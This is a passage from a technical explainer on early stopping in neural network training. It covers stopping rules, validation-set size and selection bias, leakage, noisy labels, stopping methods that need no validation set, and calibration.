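| 5 | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0 | 0% |
| 6 | 0.49 | 0.46 | 1 | 6.5% |
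| 7 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 2 | 8.7% |
| 8 | 0.52 | 0.46 | 3 | 13.0% |

- With a patience of 1, training stops at epoch 4 and returns the checkpoint from epoch 3. It misses the better one at epoch 5.
- With a patience of 3, the improvement at epoch 5 resets the count. Training stops at epoch 8 and returns epoch 5.
- A 5% generalisation-loss rule tolerates the small rise at epoch 4, stops at epoch 6 and also returns epoch 5. It finds the same checkpoint as a patience of 3 with two fewer epochs of training.
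- A 2% generalisation-loss rule stops at epoch 4 and returns epoch 3.

The interval between validation checks also matters. Someone who checked only at epochs 2, 4, 6 and 8 would see losses of 0.51, 0.48, 0.49 and 0.52, and the best available checkpoint would be the one from epoch 4.

When a stopping rule doesn't wait long enough for the validation loss to improve, training ends just after a small rise in that loss, while the training loss is still falling quickly. Repeat runs with different starting parameters also stop at very different epochs. The simplest check is to let one run continue and see whether the validation loss reaches a lower minimum.

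### What Prechelt's study found

Prechelt compared 14 rules from the three families on 12 real problems, nine of them classification tasks. The networks had 12 layouts of hidden units, each with two types of output unit, making 24 architectures. Three random splits of each dataset and three runs per layout gave 1,296 training runs. Prechelt applied every rule to every run, so differences between runs did not distort the comparison.

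The table lists six of the 14 rules to show the range of results. Training time and test error are relative to $GL_2$, and the last column gives the share of runs in which the rule reached the lowest validation error reached by any of the 14.

| Rule | Training time | Test error | Found the lowest validation error |
|---|---|---|---|
| $UP_2$ | 0.77 | 1.024 | 59% |
| $GL_2$ | 1.00 | 1.000 | 72% |
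| $UP_4$ | 1.57 | 0.997 | 67% |
| $GL_5$ | 2.01 | 0.991 | 77% |
| $UP_6$ | 2.38 | 0.990 | 74% |
| $PQ_3$ | 3.10 | 0.988 | 80% |

Test error was about 4% lower with $PQ_3$ than with the fastest rule, $UP_2$, but training took about four times as long. The 4% is relative, so an error of 0.100 would become about 0.096. Switching from $UP_2$ to $GL_2$ gave two thirds of the improvement and increased training time by about 30%. Switching from $GL_2$ to $PQ_3$ gave the remaining third but roughly tripled the training time.

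Prechelt recommended fast stopping rules unless a small improvement justifies a lot of extra training. The $UP$ rules gave a good trade-off between training time and average results for a single run. The $GL$ rules were a good choice for someone who trains several networks and keeps the best, because they more often found the lowest validation error for the time they took. But no family of rules had a large advantage, and the results varied greatly between problems. The journal version, *Automatic Early Stopping Using Cross Validation* (1998), found broadly the same trends for large and small networks separately, except that the $PQ$ rules gave a better trade-off for very small networks.

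All the networks were tiny by today's standards. The largest had either one hidden layer of 32 units or two hidden layers of 16 and 8 units, and the datasets had between 214 and 7,200 examples. Prechelt trained the networks with squared error, using the whole training set at each step. He expected similar behaviour with other training algorithms and error functions, but only on tasks of roughly the same size and difficulty.

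Waiting longer to stop probably still adds a lot of training time and usually improves accuracy a little, but the fourfold and 4% figures are not a reliable guide for training a large network. Prechelt observed that successive minima of the validation error differed little in depth, which is not true of a network with strong double descent. The study also compared stopping rules with one another, not with full training, so the 4% figure does not measure how much early stopping gains over full training.

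### How much data to hold out

Every photograph in the validation set is one fewer to learn from. Amari, Murata and colleagues worked out the best division in *Statistical Theory of Overtraining*, for a network with $m$ parameters and $t$ labelled examples. If a share $r$ goes to training and $r'$ to validation, the expected loss on new data exceeds the lowest possible by about

$$\frac{1}{4t}\left(\frac{2m-1}{r} + \frac{1}{r'}\right).$$

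The first term is the cost of having less training data, and the second is the cost of choosing the stopping point from a small validation set. With many parameters the first term dominates, so nearly all the data should go to training. The best share to hold out is approximately

$$r' = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2m}},$$

or 7% for 100 parameters.

For a network with a million parameters, the formula gives 0.07%. That is one of the 1,500 photographs outside the test set, which is useless for choosing an epoch. The formula fails because its assumptions don't hold here. Amari and colleagues assumed far more examples than parameters, and a network able to reproduce exactly the process that generated the labels. Under those conditions, they found that it is better not to stop early. Even knowing the perfect stopping time would help only as much as removing half a parameter.

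Their simulations used a network with 108 parameters. With more than 30 examples per parameter, early stopping made the results slightly worse, because the validation set took data away from training. With fewer examples, early stopping clearly helped, and the formula still gave a good size for the validation set. But the plotted simulations went no lower than about 18 examples per parameter, whereas an over-parameterised network typically has less than one.

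It is more useful to start from how precise the accuracy estimate needs to be for the decision. The standard error of an accuracy $a$ measured on $n$ examples is $\sqrt{a(1-a)/n}$. At 90% accuracy, this is 1.3 points with 500 photographs, about one point with 1,000 and 3 points with 100. So with 100 photographs, a two-point difference between checkpoints could easily be chance.

Comparisons between checkpoints are somewhat more precise than these figures suggest, because both checkpoints classify the same photographs and make many of the same mistakes. Only photographs that exactly one checkpoint classifies correctly affect the difference. In the running example, mistakes rise from 40 at epoch 20 to 55 at epoch 100. Suppose 25 photographs went from right to wrong and 10 from wrong to right. The difference is 15 photographs with a standard error of about $\sqrt{35}$, or 6, so it is probably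 real.

When the validation set is too small, validation accuracy fluctuates by about one standard error while the training loss falls smoothly. Collecting more labels helps, and so does cross-validation, which trains several networks and holds out a different part of the data for each. *On Cross-Validation for Hyperparameter Optimization of Deep Learning Image Classifiers* (2026) found that, on medical images, cross-validation predicted later test performance better than a single validation set in all 24 comparisons, with the largest advantage on small datasets. Cross-validation multiplies the computation needed for training by the number of networks, but this matters little with 1,000 photographs.

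All these calculations assume correct validation labels. Wrong ones add a further source of error that a larger set may not remove.

### Why the best validation score is too good

*BRIDGE* (2026), a paper on checking updates to clinical models, explains that the validation score of a single model fixed in advance is unbiased, but the best of many validation scores is partly due to luck.

Suppose ten checkpoints are equally accurate and their measured scores vary independently with a standard error of 1.3 points. On average, the highest score will be about 2 points above the true accuracy, or more than 3 points above with 100 checkpoints. Neighbouring checkpoints make many of the same mistakes, so the real bias is smaller, but it still grows with the number of checks.

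Chang, Zhang and Wu (2026) measured this bias in *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning*. They took 75 completed runs of language models fine-tuned on mathematics or common-sense questions, with 10 to 31 checkpoints each. For each run, they split the evaluation questions in half at random, chose the most accurate checkpoint on one half, and compared it with the last checkpoint on both halves. The chosen checkpoint was 1.33 points better on the half used to choose it but only 0.05 points better on the other half, a difference too small to distinguish from zero, so almost all of the apparent gain was luck.

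How much the bias matters depends on the setting:

- Roth (2026), in *Which Leakage Types Matter?*, stopped training on the same data that gave the final score. Over 2,047 tabular datasets, this raised the reported AUC by 0.008 on average. (AUC is the chance that a classifier ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5.)
- Rajabi, Ribeiro and colleagues obtained AUC estimates above 0.9 on random data in *Amplified Early Stopping Bias*, by choosing the stopping point on the part of the data they were scoring. The problem grew with network depth and was especially severe on small datasets.
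- Roelofs and colleagues (2019) found little evidence of substantial overfitting when they compared public and final rankings in over a hundred machine learning competitions, in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*. Participants had scored their models repeatedly on the same held-out data.

The competition result is more reassuring for someone with a large validation set than for someone with a few hundred examples. Choosing a checkpoint by a biased validation score can still give a good model. If several checkpoints are about equally good, choosing the one with the luckiest validation score does no harm, as long as the reported score comes from the test set.

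Selecting by validation score sometimes leads to a poor choice. In *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization*, Schneider, Bischl and Feurer (2025) studied searches over training settings that had found a real improvement at some point. In about 60% of these searches, the final choice was the best of the settings that had held the top validation score at some point in the search. In about 10%, the final choice was worse than the setting the search started with. These searches were over settings, not epochs, but anyone who tries many settings and keeps the best epoch of each is also choosing from a very large number of scores.

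A checkpoint whose validation error is low by chance appears as an isolated dip, with clearly higher error on both sides, while a real optimum is usually a broader valley. Test error doesn't dip at the lucky checkpoint, but whoever chooses the checkpoint should look at test error only after making the choice.

### Learning-rate schedules

The learning rate sets the size of each training step, and most modern recipes lower it during training. In the common cosine schedule, the rate at step $t$ of a run planned for $T$ steps is

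$$\eta(t) = \frac{\eta_{\max}}{2}\left(1 + \cos\frac{\pi t}{T}\right),$$

ignoring the short warm-up at the start. Halfway through a 100-epoch run, the rate is still half its maximum. A run planned for 50 epochs would by then have reduced it to zero. The two networks have both trained for 50 epochs, but as *Survey of Optimizers* (2026) stresses, they are not equivalent, because the planned end point affects every step.

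A learning rate that drops during training can mislead a stopping rule. While the rate is high, the network keeps overshooting, and its validation loss may be noisy or flat. When the rate drops, the loss often falls sharply, so a patience rule that stops on the plateau misses the improvement. In a longer run, this problem shows up as a flat stretch in the validation curve that ends exactly when the learning rate drops.

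One solution is to keep the learning rate constant for most of training and lower it only at the end, in a "cooldown". *Scaling Laws and Compute-Optimal Training Beyond Fixed Training Durations* (Hägele et al., 2024) found that a cooldown lasting less than 20% of the run can match a cosine schedule on language models. The practitioner then doesn't have to fix the end point in advance, and can save checkpoints from the constant phase, run a short cooldown from two or three promising ones, and compare the results on the validation set.

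The length of the cooldown still needs testing. In *IMU-1* (2026), a small language model had a training loss of 3.188 after the constant phase alone. With a cooldown over 20% of the run, the loss was 3.125, the same as with a cosine schedule. With a 10% cooldown it was 3.234, worse than with no cooldown.

The loss curve can also flatten at the end of a run partly because the falling learning rate has made the steps tiny. A longer run might therefore still do better, even if the curve is flat.

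### Leakage between the sets

Leakage means that information passes between the training data and the data meant to test the model. If the training set contains near-copies of validation photographs, the network can classify those photographs correctly by memorising the copies. Suppose 100 of the 500 validation photographs have near-copies with correct labels. At epoch 100, the network classifies nearly all of those 100 correctly but gets 11% of the other 400 wrong. The measured error is about 8.8% instead of 11%, which hides part of the harm from training too long.

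*BRIDGE* lists other forms of the problem besides duplicates, such as records from the same person in both sets and information from a later date reaching an earlier stage. In recordings of brain activity, the equivalent mistake is to use responses to the same picture or sound for both training and testing. *The Repeated-Stimulus Confound in Electroencephalography* (2025) estimates that this overstated published accuracies by 4.46% to 7.42%.

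Some leaks matter far more than others. Roth found that rescaling the data before splitting it, which textbooks commonly warn against, barely changed AUC. Copying test examples into the training data did much more harm, especially for methods that can fit individual examples exactly. Roth tested only tabular data and no deep networks, but the results suggest that over-parameterised networks are particularly vulnerable to this kind of leak.

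With leakage, the validation curve follows the training curve down for a suspiciously long time and barely rises as the network memorises. Another sign, according to Google, is a regular up-and-down pattern in the validation score, which can mean that the sets overlap or that the training data is badly shuffled. The problem will not show in the test score if the test set contains the same near-copies. The remedy is to remove duplicates and split the data by animal, patient or date before training, so that the validation set differs from the training set in the same way as future data will.

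### Retraining on all the data

After choosing a stopping point, the owner could put the 500 validation photographs back into the training set and train the network again from the beginning. Prechelt advised this for real applications, and in the running example it would increase the training data by 50%. But the owner would then have no validation set for deciding when to stop the new run.

The old stopping point does not transfer exactly to the larger training set. With batches of 50, the first run took 20 steps per epoch, so stopping at epoch 20 meant 400 steps. With 1,500 photographs, 20 epochs is 600 steps, and 400 steps is about 13 epochs. Keeping 20 epochs shows the network each photograph as often as before, while keeping 400 steps holds the total amount of training fixed, and neither is always right. The added photographs also have hand-checked labels, so the share of wrong labels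 falls from 5% to 3.3%, which changes the best stopping time.

Cross-validation gives a safer estimate of the best epoch because it shows how much that epoch varies between splits. If it is always between 18 and 25, retraining for about 20 epochs is low-risk. If it ranges from 10 to 80, it is better to keep the original checkpoint. The untouched test set can still be used to evaluate the retrained network, but using it to choose between the old and new networks would bias the result. Only the training curve is available during retraining, and it looks normal even if the run goes on too long.

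### Stopping early or choosing afterwards

Instead of using a stopping rule, one can train for a fixed time, save checkpoints and choose the one with the best validation performance afterwards. This is the same as setting the patience to the length of the run. It takes more compute, but a temporary drop in validation performance early in the run cannot end training.

Apicella and colleagues compared the two approaches on 26 tabular datasets, using networks with one hidden layer, and on two image datasets, using a 50-layer residual network. They measured how far the chosen checkpoint's test score fell short of the best test score anywhere in the run, as a percentage of that best score. In the worst 5% of cases, the shortfall in accuracy for networks trained with cross-entropy was at least:

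| Data | Measured on the validation set | Choosing afterwards | Patience of 20 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tabular | Loss | 12.5% | 17.1% |
| Tabular | Accuracy | 10.4% | 19.8% |
| Images | Loss | 18.3% | 18.3% |
| Images | Accuracy | 1.8% | 3.0% |

On the tabular data, stopping early was clearly riskier, especially with accuracy as the signal, because accuracy often stays unchanged for many epochs and the rule treats a tie as a failure to improve. But the tabular runs lasted up to 20,000 epochs, so a patience of 20 was only a thousandth of the maximum, and a longer patience would probably have narrowed the difference. On images, stopping early made little or no difference with this training loss. The best test score in each run is also partly due to luck, so even an ideal rule would fall somewhat short of it.

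*A reproducible and extensible framework for benchmarking competing risks survival models* (2026) reports a similar result from a smaller comparison. Two deep networks that predict patient outcomes generally did better when trained for a fixed 300 epochs than with early stopping, though on only one dataset.

Google recommends training for a fixed number of steps and choosing the best checkpoint afterwards, and considers stopping rules usually unnecessary. Google's *Determine the number of steps for each training run* suggests setting the run length by finding how many steps the network needs to fit the training set perfectly, at a constant learning rate and without augmentation or regularisation. If the best checkpoint is then always in the first 10% of the run, the runs are much too long. If it is consistently in the last 25%, longer runs may help, with a new learning-rate schedule to match.

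Choosing a checkpoint after training does not guarantee a better model than keeping the last one. On mathematics, Chang and colleagues found that increasing the validation set from 32 to about 310 examples improved the chosen checkpoint's test accuracy by 0.32 points. With the larger set, choosing by validation accuracy still beat the last checkpoint by only 0.01 points, with a margin of error of about a third of a point.

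Training the photograph network takes little compute, so it is better to choose the stopping epoch after the run has finished. The network fits all 1,000 labels by epoch 100, so a first run of 200 or 300 epochs would show whether the validation error recovers. A stopping rule makes more sense when each run takes a lot of compute or when there are dozens of settings to try. The patience should then be longer than the fluctuations and plateaus seen in at least one full-length run.

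## Stopping when validation labels are noisy or missing

When training labels are noisy, validation labels are usually equally noisy because the same annotators wrote both. Researchers can still use such labels to choose a good checkpoint if the mistakes are random, but may choose a bad one if annotators tend to confuse particular classes, such as certain animals.

### What random mistakes do to validation accuracy

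Suppose there are two classes and annotators flip each label with probability $r$, whatever the photograph shows. A network with true accuracy $a$ agrees with the label when both are right, which has probability $a(1-r)$, or when both are wrong, which has probability $(1-a)r$. Adding these gives

$$\text{observed accuracy} = r + (1 - 2r)\,a.$$

When $r$ is 20%, true accuracies of 90% and 85% become 74% and 71%. The gap shrinks from 5 points to 3, but the better checkpoint still scores higher.

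Toner and Storkey (2024), in *Noisy Early Stopping for Noisy Labels*, give the version for $c$ classes. If a share $\eta$ of the labels is wrong and every wrong class is equally likely,

$$\text{observed error} = \eta + \left(1 - \frac{c\,\eta}{c-1}\right) \times \text{true error}.$$

The ranking stays the same as long as $\eta$ is below $(c-1)/c$, which is 67% for three classes and 90% for ten. In the running example, with 5% wrong labels, the 3-point gap between epochs 20 and 100 would shrink only to about 2.8 points.

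More label noise makes the difference between these two checkpoints harder to detect. With hand-checked labels, the difference was 15 photographs, with a standard error of about 6. With 30% of the labels wrong, the expected difference would be about 8, with a standard error of about 5.5. The owner would need nearly three times as many validation photographs to be equally sure.

The formulas apply to accuracy, not to loss. Suppose 10% of two-class labels are wrong and a network gives the true class a probability of 0.9 on every photograph. Its average cross-entropy is 0.11 on clean labels and 0.33 on the noisy ones. If the probability rises to 0.99, the clean loss falls to 0.01, but the noisy loss rises to 0.47. Early stopping based on the noisy loss would therefore end training once the network's confidence exceeded the fraction of correct labels, even if its predictions were still improving.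 Accuracy is a safer stopping criterion when validation labels are noisy.

### Mistakes that change the ranking

Suppose a validation set has 100 photographs of each animal, and annotators label 40% of the dogs "cat" but make no other mistakes. Checkpoint A misclassifies 20 of the dogs as cats, and checkpoint B misclassifies 10 of the chickens as dogs. Both classify every other photograph correctly.

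| | True mistakes | Expected disagreements with the labels |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint A | 20 | 44 |
| Checkpoint B | 10 | 50 |

A looks better although it makes twice as many mistakes. Annotators also often label dogs as cats, so calling a dog "cat" adds only 0.2 disagreements with the labels on average, while each misclassified chicken adds one.

Toner and Storkey proved that the ranking is safe for every possible set of models only when mistakes are equally common for all inputs and spread evenly over the wrong classes. With other kinds of noise, it is safe under extra conditions. For example, it is safe if the checkpoints include the best possible classifier and the true class is still the most common label for every kind of input, which Toner and Storkey call class-preserving noise. If annotators labelled most long-haired cats "dog", the noise would not be class-preserving, and even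 the best possible classifier could rank below one that had learned the annotators' mistake.

### Noisy Early Stopping in practice

Despite these warnings, stopping on noisy validation accuracy worked well for neural networks. Toner and Storkey put the same kind of label noise in the training and validation sets, measured validation accuracy after every epoch and used a patience of ten epochs. They compared this with stopping on clean validation labels, using ten noisy versions of standard image datasets and six loss functions. In 93% of the 60 combinations of dataset and loss function, stopping on noisy labels gave higher accuracy on clean test data than stopping on clean labels, or the two uncertainty ranges overlapped.

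On MNIST with evenly spread noise and cross-entropy loss, the noisy rule reached 88.4%, the clean rule 88.3%, and training without early stopping 34.2%. On CIFAR-100 with class-dependent noise, both rules reached 73.3%, compared with 70.6% without early stopping.

The 93% comes from a lenient test, because each result averages only three runs and some ranges are very wide. With squared error on a set of handwritten characters with input-dependent noise, the noisy rule averaged 53.9%, give or take 28 points, while the clean rule averaged 75.1%. These ranges overlap, so the result counts as a success. The noisy rule beat training without early stopping in only 75% of the combinations. In some of the others, the clean rule lost too, so the problem there was stopping too early, not the validation labels.

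The theory does not explain why class-dependent noise did so little harm. Toner and Storkey also used noisy accuracy to choose the depth of a decision tree, on data where annotators would confuse specific pairs of classes 42% of the time. The tree they chose was 18 points less accurate on clean labels than the tree with the best depth. On the same data, a neural network's noisy and clean accuracy peaked at almost the same epoch. When they raised the noise on MNIST until it was no longer class-preserving, stopping by noisy accuracy and stopping by clean accuracy immediately gave different results.

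Someone with unchecked validation labels can therefore start by using accuracy on those labels to decide when to stop, but should check a sample by hand to see whether the labelling errors cluster in one class or one kind of photograph.

### Comparing gradients with their uncertainty

Holding out labels also takes data away from training, which matters most when data are scarce. Mahsereci, Lassner and colleagues (2017), in *Early Stopping without a Validation Set*, proposed an early alternative that watches the gradients. The training set is only a sample, so the average gradient for each parameter has a standard error. Once the gradients are no larger than their standard errors, further steps probably fit accidents of the sample. With $M$ training examples and $D$ parameters, the rule stops training when

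$$\frac{1}{D}\sum_{k=1}^{D} \frac{g_k^2}{v_k/M} < 1,$$

where $g_k$ is the average gradient for parameter $k$ and $v_k$ is the variance of that gradient across examples. Suppose there are 1,000 examples and the gradients for one parameter have a standard deviation of 0.5. An average gradient of 0.05 contributes 10 to the sum, which favours continuing. An average of 0.01 contributes 0.4, which favours stopping. For training in small batches, the batch size replaces $M$.

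Mahsereci and colleagues first tried the rule on logistic regression, a linear classifier, using a breast cancer dataset with 200 examples available for training. When they held out 60 of these for validation, the validation loss fell throughout the run and so gave no stopping point. With the gradient rule, the model trained on all 200 examples and stopped at a lower test loss than the model trained on the other 140 reached at any point. On MNIST, with a network of about 12 million parameters, the rule did as well as or better than a 10,000-image validation set in three runs with small batches. In a run that used the whole training set at each step, it stopped too early, with a test loss of about 0.12 instead of 0.09.

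The rule assumes that the model generalises better at some point during training than it does once it has fitted the training data. When Mahsereci and colleagues chose starting weights from which the test loss never rose, the rule stopped training too soon. It could also stop too soon on large image networks that do best when trained to the end. The researchers did not test the rule with deliberately wrong labels.

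### Counting changed predictions

Label Wave, a method from Yuan, Feng and Liu (2024), in *Early Stopping Against Label Noise Without Validation Data*, was designed for noisy labels. It watches how many training examples get a different predicted class from one epoch to the next:

1. After each epoch, count the training examples whose predicted class has changed since the previous epoch.
2. Average the count over the last few epochs to smooth it.
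3. Apply a patience rule to this average, and keep the checkpoint where it was lowest.

The count falls while the network learns shared patterns. When the network starts fitting wrong labels, this also changes its predictions on many correctly labelled examples, so the count rises. The count falls again later, as the network memorises individual labels. The method therefore needs to stop training at the first minimum, not at the lowest point of a full run.

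On CIFAR-10 with 20% to 80% wrong labels, the chosen checkpoint's test accuracy was on average less than one percentage point below the highest in the same run, so choosing with a clean validation set could have raised accuracy by no more than that gap. The gap was also below one point on CIFAR-10 where human annotators had mislabelled about 40% of the images, and on Clothing1M, a set of a million shop photographs with automatically generated labels.

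Yuan and colleagues also compared Label Wave with held-out validation on CIFAR-10 with 40% wrong labels. Label Wave reached 81.6% accuracy, compared with 80.3% for validation with 5% of the data held out and 77.4% with 30% held out. Much of this advantage probably comes from the extra training data.

The method does not work when there is very little or no noise, because the count may never rise. Yuan and colleagues say that early stopping may not be needed in that case. The lowest noise level they report is 10%, so it is unclear whether the method would work for the photograph network, which has 5% noise.

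### Alignment between gradients and weights

Hölzl, Rueckert and Kaissis (2025), in *Gradient-Weight Alignment as a Train-Time Proxy for Generalization in Classification Tasks*, look at whether individual examples support what the network has already learned. Let $w$ be the weights of the last layer and $g_i$ the direction in which example $i$ pushes them. The example's alignment score is the cosine of the angle between the two:

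$$\gamma_i = \frac{g_i \cdot w}{\lVert g_i \rVert\, \lVert w \rVert}.$$

An ordinary cat labelled "cat" tends to push the weights further the way they already point, so its score is positive. The same cat labelled "dog" tends to push against them, so its score is negative. The measure for the whole dataset is

$$\text{GWA} = \frac{\text{average of } \gamma_i}{\text{excess kurtosis of } \gamma_i + 1.2}.$$

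A few examples with extreme scores raise the excess kurtosis, which lowers GWA. The algorithm computes the scores batch by batch during normal training, leaves out the first 10% of the run, and picks the point where GWA is highest. On ImageNet it added about 2.5 seconds per epoch, compared with 16 seconds to evaluate a validation set made from 1% of the data.

The table gives test accuracy on CIFAR-10 and on versions with real annotator mistakes, averaged over three runs. ConvNeXt is a modern convolutional network.

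| Network and share of wrong labels | 10% held out | 1% held out | Label Wave | GWA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision transformer, 0% | 81.10% | 79.99% | 81.00% | 81.57% |
| Vision transformer, 9% | 78.31% | 78.70% | 78.37% | 78.93% |
| Vision transformer, 17% | 75.23% | 74.75% | 75.02% | 75.70% |
| ConvNeXt, 0% | 89.86% | 90.62% | 89.84% | 89.73% |
| ConvNeXt, 9% | 85.33% | 86.05% | 85.14% | 86.08% |
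| ConvNeXt, 17% | 82.30% | 83.01% | 81.15% | 82.55% |

GWA beat stopping on the 10% validation set by 0.4 points on average, but it had more data to train on, and repeat runs often differed by a point or more. Label Wave did worse than in its creators' own tests and never beat the better of the two validation sets. With ConvNeXt and 17% wrong labels, it was almost two points behind. When there is enough labelled data, neither rule is clearly better than setting aside a small validation set.

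### A stopping time calculated in advance

Hoang, Berret and colleagues (2026), in *A Data-dependent Early Stopping Rule using Rademacher Complexity with L1-norm*, calculate a stopping time without training the model at all. For a linear model with weights $a$ and $n$ training examples, they start from a guarantee that the average absolute error on new data is, apart from a fixed allowance for chance, at most

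$$\text{average absolute training error} + \frac{2C\,\lVert a \rVert}{\sqrt{n}},$$

where $C$ limits the typical length of the inputs. The second term comes from Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a collection of models can fit random labels. During training the first term falls and the second rises as the weights grow. The rule stops where their sum first stops falling, and for a linear model the eigenvalues of the data determine that time in advance.

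They tested it on distinguishing handwritten threes from fives, using 10,000 training images. They first trained a small network, then froze everything except the ten weights in its last layer and retrained those from zero. The rule put the stopping point at step 342, while the test loss was lowest at step 356. The test loss was 0.1166 at both steps and 0.1172 after full training, so stopping early made little difference in this example.

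The rule fails when a model has more parameters than examples, because it stops training almost immediately. Hoang and colleagues recommend it for models with fewer parameters than examples, and they did not test it with wrong labels. It might suit training a small linear classifier on the features of an already trained network, but not training the whole network.

### Holding the network to its early predictions

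All these rules choose one moment at which to stop learning from every example. Liu, Razavian and colleagues (2020), in *Early-Learning Regularization Prevents Memorization of Noisy Labels*, instead keep training but penalise the network for abandoning its early predictions. For each example they keep a target $t_i$, a running average of the probabilities $p_i$ that the network has given it:

$$t_i \leftarrow \beta\, t_i + (1-\beta)\, p_i.$$

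The loss is then

$$\text{cross-entropy} + \frac{\lambda}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log\left(1 - p_i \cdot t_i\right),$$

where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty and $p_i \cdot t_i$ is large when the current prediction agrees with the target.

If an ordinary cat is labelled "dog", and the prediction and the target both give 0.9 to cat and 0.1 to dog, cross-entropy pushes the cat score down with a strength of 0.9. The added term pushes it up with a strength of $0.4\lambda$, so the two cancel if $\lambda$ is 2.25. For a correctly labelled cat with the same probabilities, cross-entropy pushes the cat score up with a strength of 0.1, and the added term, with the same $\lambda$, raises this to 1.0. The network therefore keeps learning from the correct labels after ordinary training would have almost stopped learning from them.

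On CIFAR-10 with evenly spread noise, a residual network had these test accuracies:

| Share of labels randomised | Cross-entropy | Early-learning regularisation |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 86.98% | 91.16% |
| 40% | 81.88% | 89.15% |
| 60% | 74.14% | 86.12% |
| 80% | 53.82% | 73.86% |

On Clothing1M, where an estimated 38.5% of labels are wrong, it raised accuracy from 69.10% to 72.87%.

In Yuan and colleagues' experiments, early-learning regularisation raised accuracy well beyond what ideal stopping achieved with ordinary cross-entropy. On CIFAR-10 with 40% wrong labels, cross-entropy averaged at most 81.8%, even at the best epoch of each run. With early-learning regularisation, the checkpoint selected using Label Wave reached 90.5%. The method still has settings to choose, including $\lambda$ and $\beta$. Liu and colleagues chose their values using validation sets, though they found that the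 results were not very sensitive to these settings.

### Separate stopping times for layers and examples

Bai, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding and Improving Early Stopping for Learning with Noisy Labels*, observed that wrong labels affect some layers more than others. If all the layers stop together, some may have trained for too long and others not long enough. Their method, progressive early stopping, trains the early layers first and then the later ones, which overfit more easily, for different numbers of epochs. Heckel and Yilmaz address a similar mismatch by using smaller step sizes for the last layer.

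The method needs no validation set while it runs, but someone has to choose the number of epochs for each part. Toner and Storkey object that it is unclear how to do this without clean labels. The method also assumes that most of the labels within each noisy class are correct, which can fail for a rare class even when few labels are wrong overall. If 10 of the 1,000 photographs showed ferrets and annotators also labelled 15 photographs of other animals "ferret" by mistake, 1.5% of all labels would be wrong, but 60% of the "ferret" labels would be.

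Yuan, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Instance-Dependent Early Stopping*, give each example its own stopping time. After every epoch they calculate each example's loss $L_t$ and treat the example as mastered if

$$\left| L_t - 2L_{t-1} + L_{t-2} \right| < \delta,$$

where $\delta$ is a small threshold. The network then skips the mastered examples when it updates its parameters, but checks them again after the next epoch, so they can return. On CIFAR and ImageNet, this reduced the number of examples used for updates by 10% to 50% with the same or slightly better accuracy.

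The rule is meant to save computation and does not separate right labels from wrong ones. It counts an ordinary cat image with losses of 0.03, 0.02 and 0.01 as mastered, and also a mislabelled one with losses of 4.60, 4.58 and 4.56. Skipping the mislabelled image may delay memorisation of its wrong label, but the rule would also skip an image of a hairless cat whose correct label the network had not yet begun to learn.

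### When a correct label looks wrong

Early in training, the network may assign a 90% probability to "dog" for a photograph of a hairless cat. Early-learning regularisation would then counteract the correct label "cat" just as strongly as it counteracts a wrong label on an ordinary photograph. Early stopping also leaves some rare examples unlearned, but the network can still learn them if it trains for longer. A regularisation penalty strong enough to cancel a wrong label could keep the network from learning the hairless cat's label throughout training.

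Alignment scores are ambiguous in the same way. Nearly all the negatively scored images that Hölzl and colleagues examined in the noisy version of CIFAR-10 were mislabelled, but those in the ordinary version were cluttered or difficult. Liu and colleagues make a related criticism of methods that train only on low-loss examples, which tend to be easy and may not be varied enough.

This damage can be hard to detect from overall accuracy. If hairless cats make up 1% of photographs, a validation set of 500 contains about five of them, and getting all five wrong lowers accuracy by one percentage point. That is less than the standard error of the measured accuracy, and far less than the gains reported for these methods at high noise levels.

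If the dataset is small, its owner can check the doubtful labels by hand, starting with the 60 training photographs whose labels differ from the network's predictions at epoch 20.

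## Stopping and calibration

With reliable validation labels, the owner of the photographs still has to decide what to measure on them. Loss and accuracy can be best at different checkpoints, largely because loss also depends on how confident the network is. A simple correction after training can fix much of the error in that confidence, so it is often better to ignore confidence when choosing when to stop.

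### How fitting every label makes a network overconfident

Suppose the photograph network gives its predicted animal the same probability $p$ on every photograph and splits the rest equally between the other two animals. The average cross-entropy is then lowest when $p$ equals the share of predictions that match the labels. At epoch 100 that share is 100% on the training photographs and 89% on new ones.

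| Probability $p$ | Training loss | Loss on new photographs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.89 | 0.117 | 0.423 |
| 0.99 | 0.010 | 0.592 |
| 0.999 | 0.001 | 0.837 |

Gradient descent minimises only the training loss, so it keeps pushing $p$ towards 1. The network still gets 55 of the 500 validation photographs wrong, but each mistake adds more to the validation loss.

In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) trained a 110-layer residual network on CIFAR-100. Test loss and test error both fell sharply when they lowered the learning rate at epoch 250. The loss then rose for the rest of the run, while the error fell from 29% to 27%. Keeping the checkpoint with the lowest loss would have reduced accuracy by about two points.

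### Measuring and correcting calibration

A classifier is calibrated if its probabilities match observed frequencies. Among all the photographs to which it gives a confidence of 80%, it should be right about 80% of the time:

$$\Pr(\text{prediction is right} \mid \text{confidence} = p) = p.$$

Few photographs get exactly the same confidence, so researchers group them into bins of similar confidence. The expected calibration error is the average gap between accuracy and confidence, weighted by the number of examples $n_b$ in each bin:

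$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\left|\text{accuracy}_b - \text{confidence}_b\right|.$$

Suppose the network's average confidence is 99% on 300 of the validation photographs, and it is right on 285 of them (95%). On the other 200, its average confidence is 85%, and it is right on 160 (80%). The expected calibration error is 0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × 5 = 4.4 percentage points.

Chance can inflate this measure on small datasets. With 500 photographs in 15 equal bins, each bin has about 33. If the true accuracy in each bin is near 90%, chance alone produces an average gap of about 4 points, even for a perfectly calibrated network. The result also depends on the number of bins, so figures from different papers are often not comparable.

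Temperature scaling is the usual correction. It divides every score $z_k$ by one number $T$, the temperature, before the softmax:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}.$$

A temperature above 1 makes the network less confident, and one below 1 makes it more confident. If the scores for cat, chicken and dog are 3.0, 6.6 and 0.9, the network gives chicken a probability of 97%. A temperature of 3 lowers this to 69%. The order of the scores stays the same, so the predicted class and the accuracy do not change. The practitioner chooses the temperature that gives the lowest cross-entropy on held-out data, which takes a fraction of a second.

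### Which networks are overconfident

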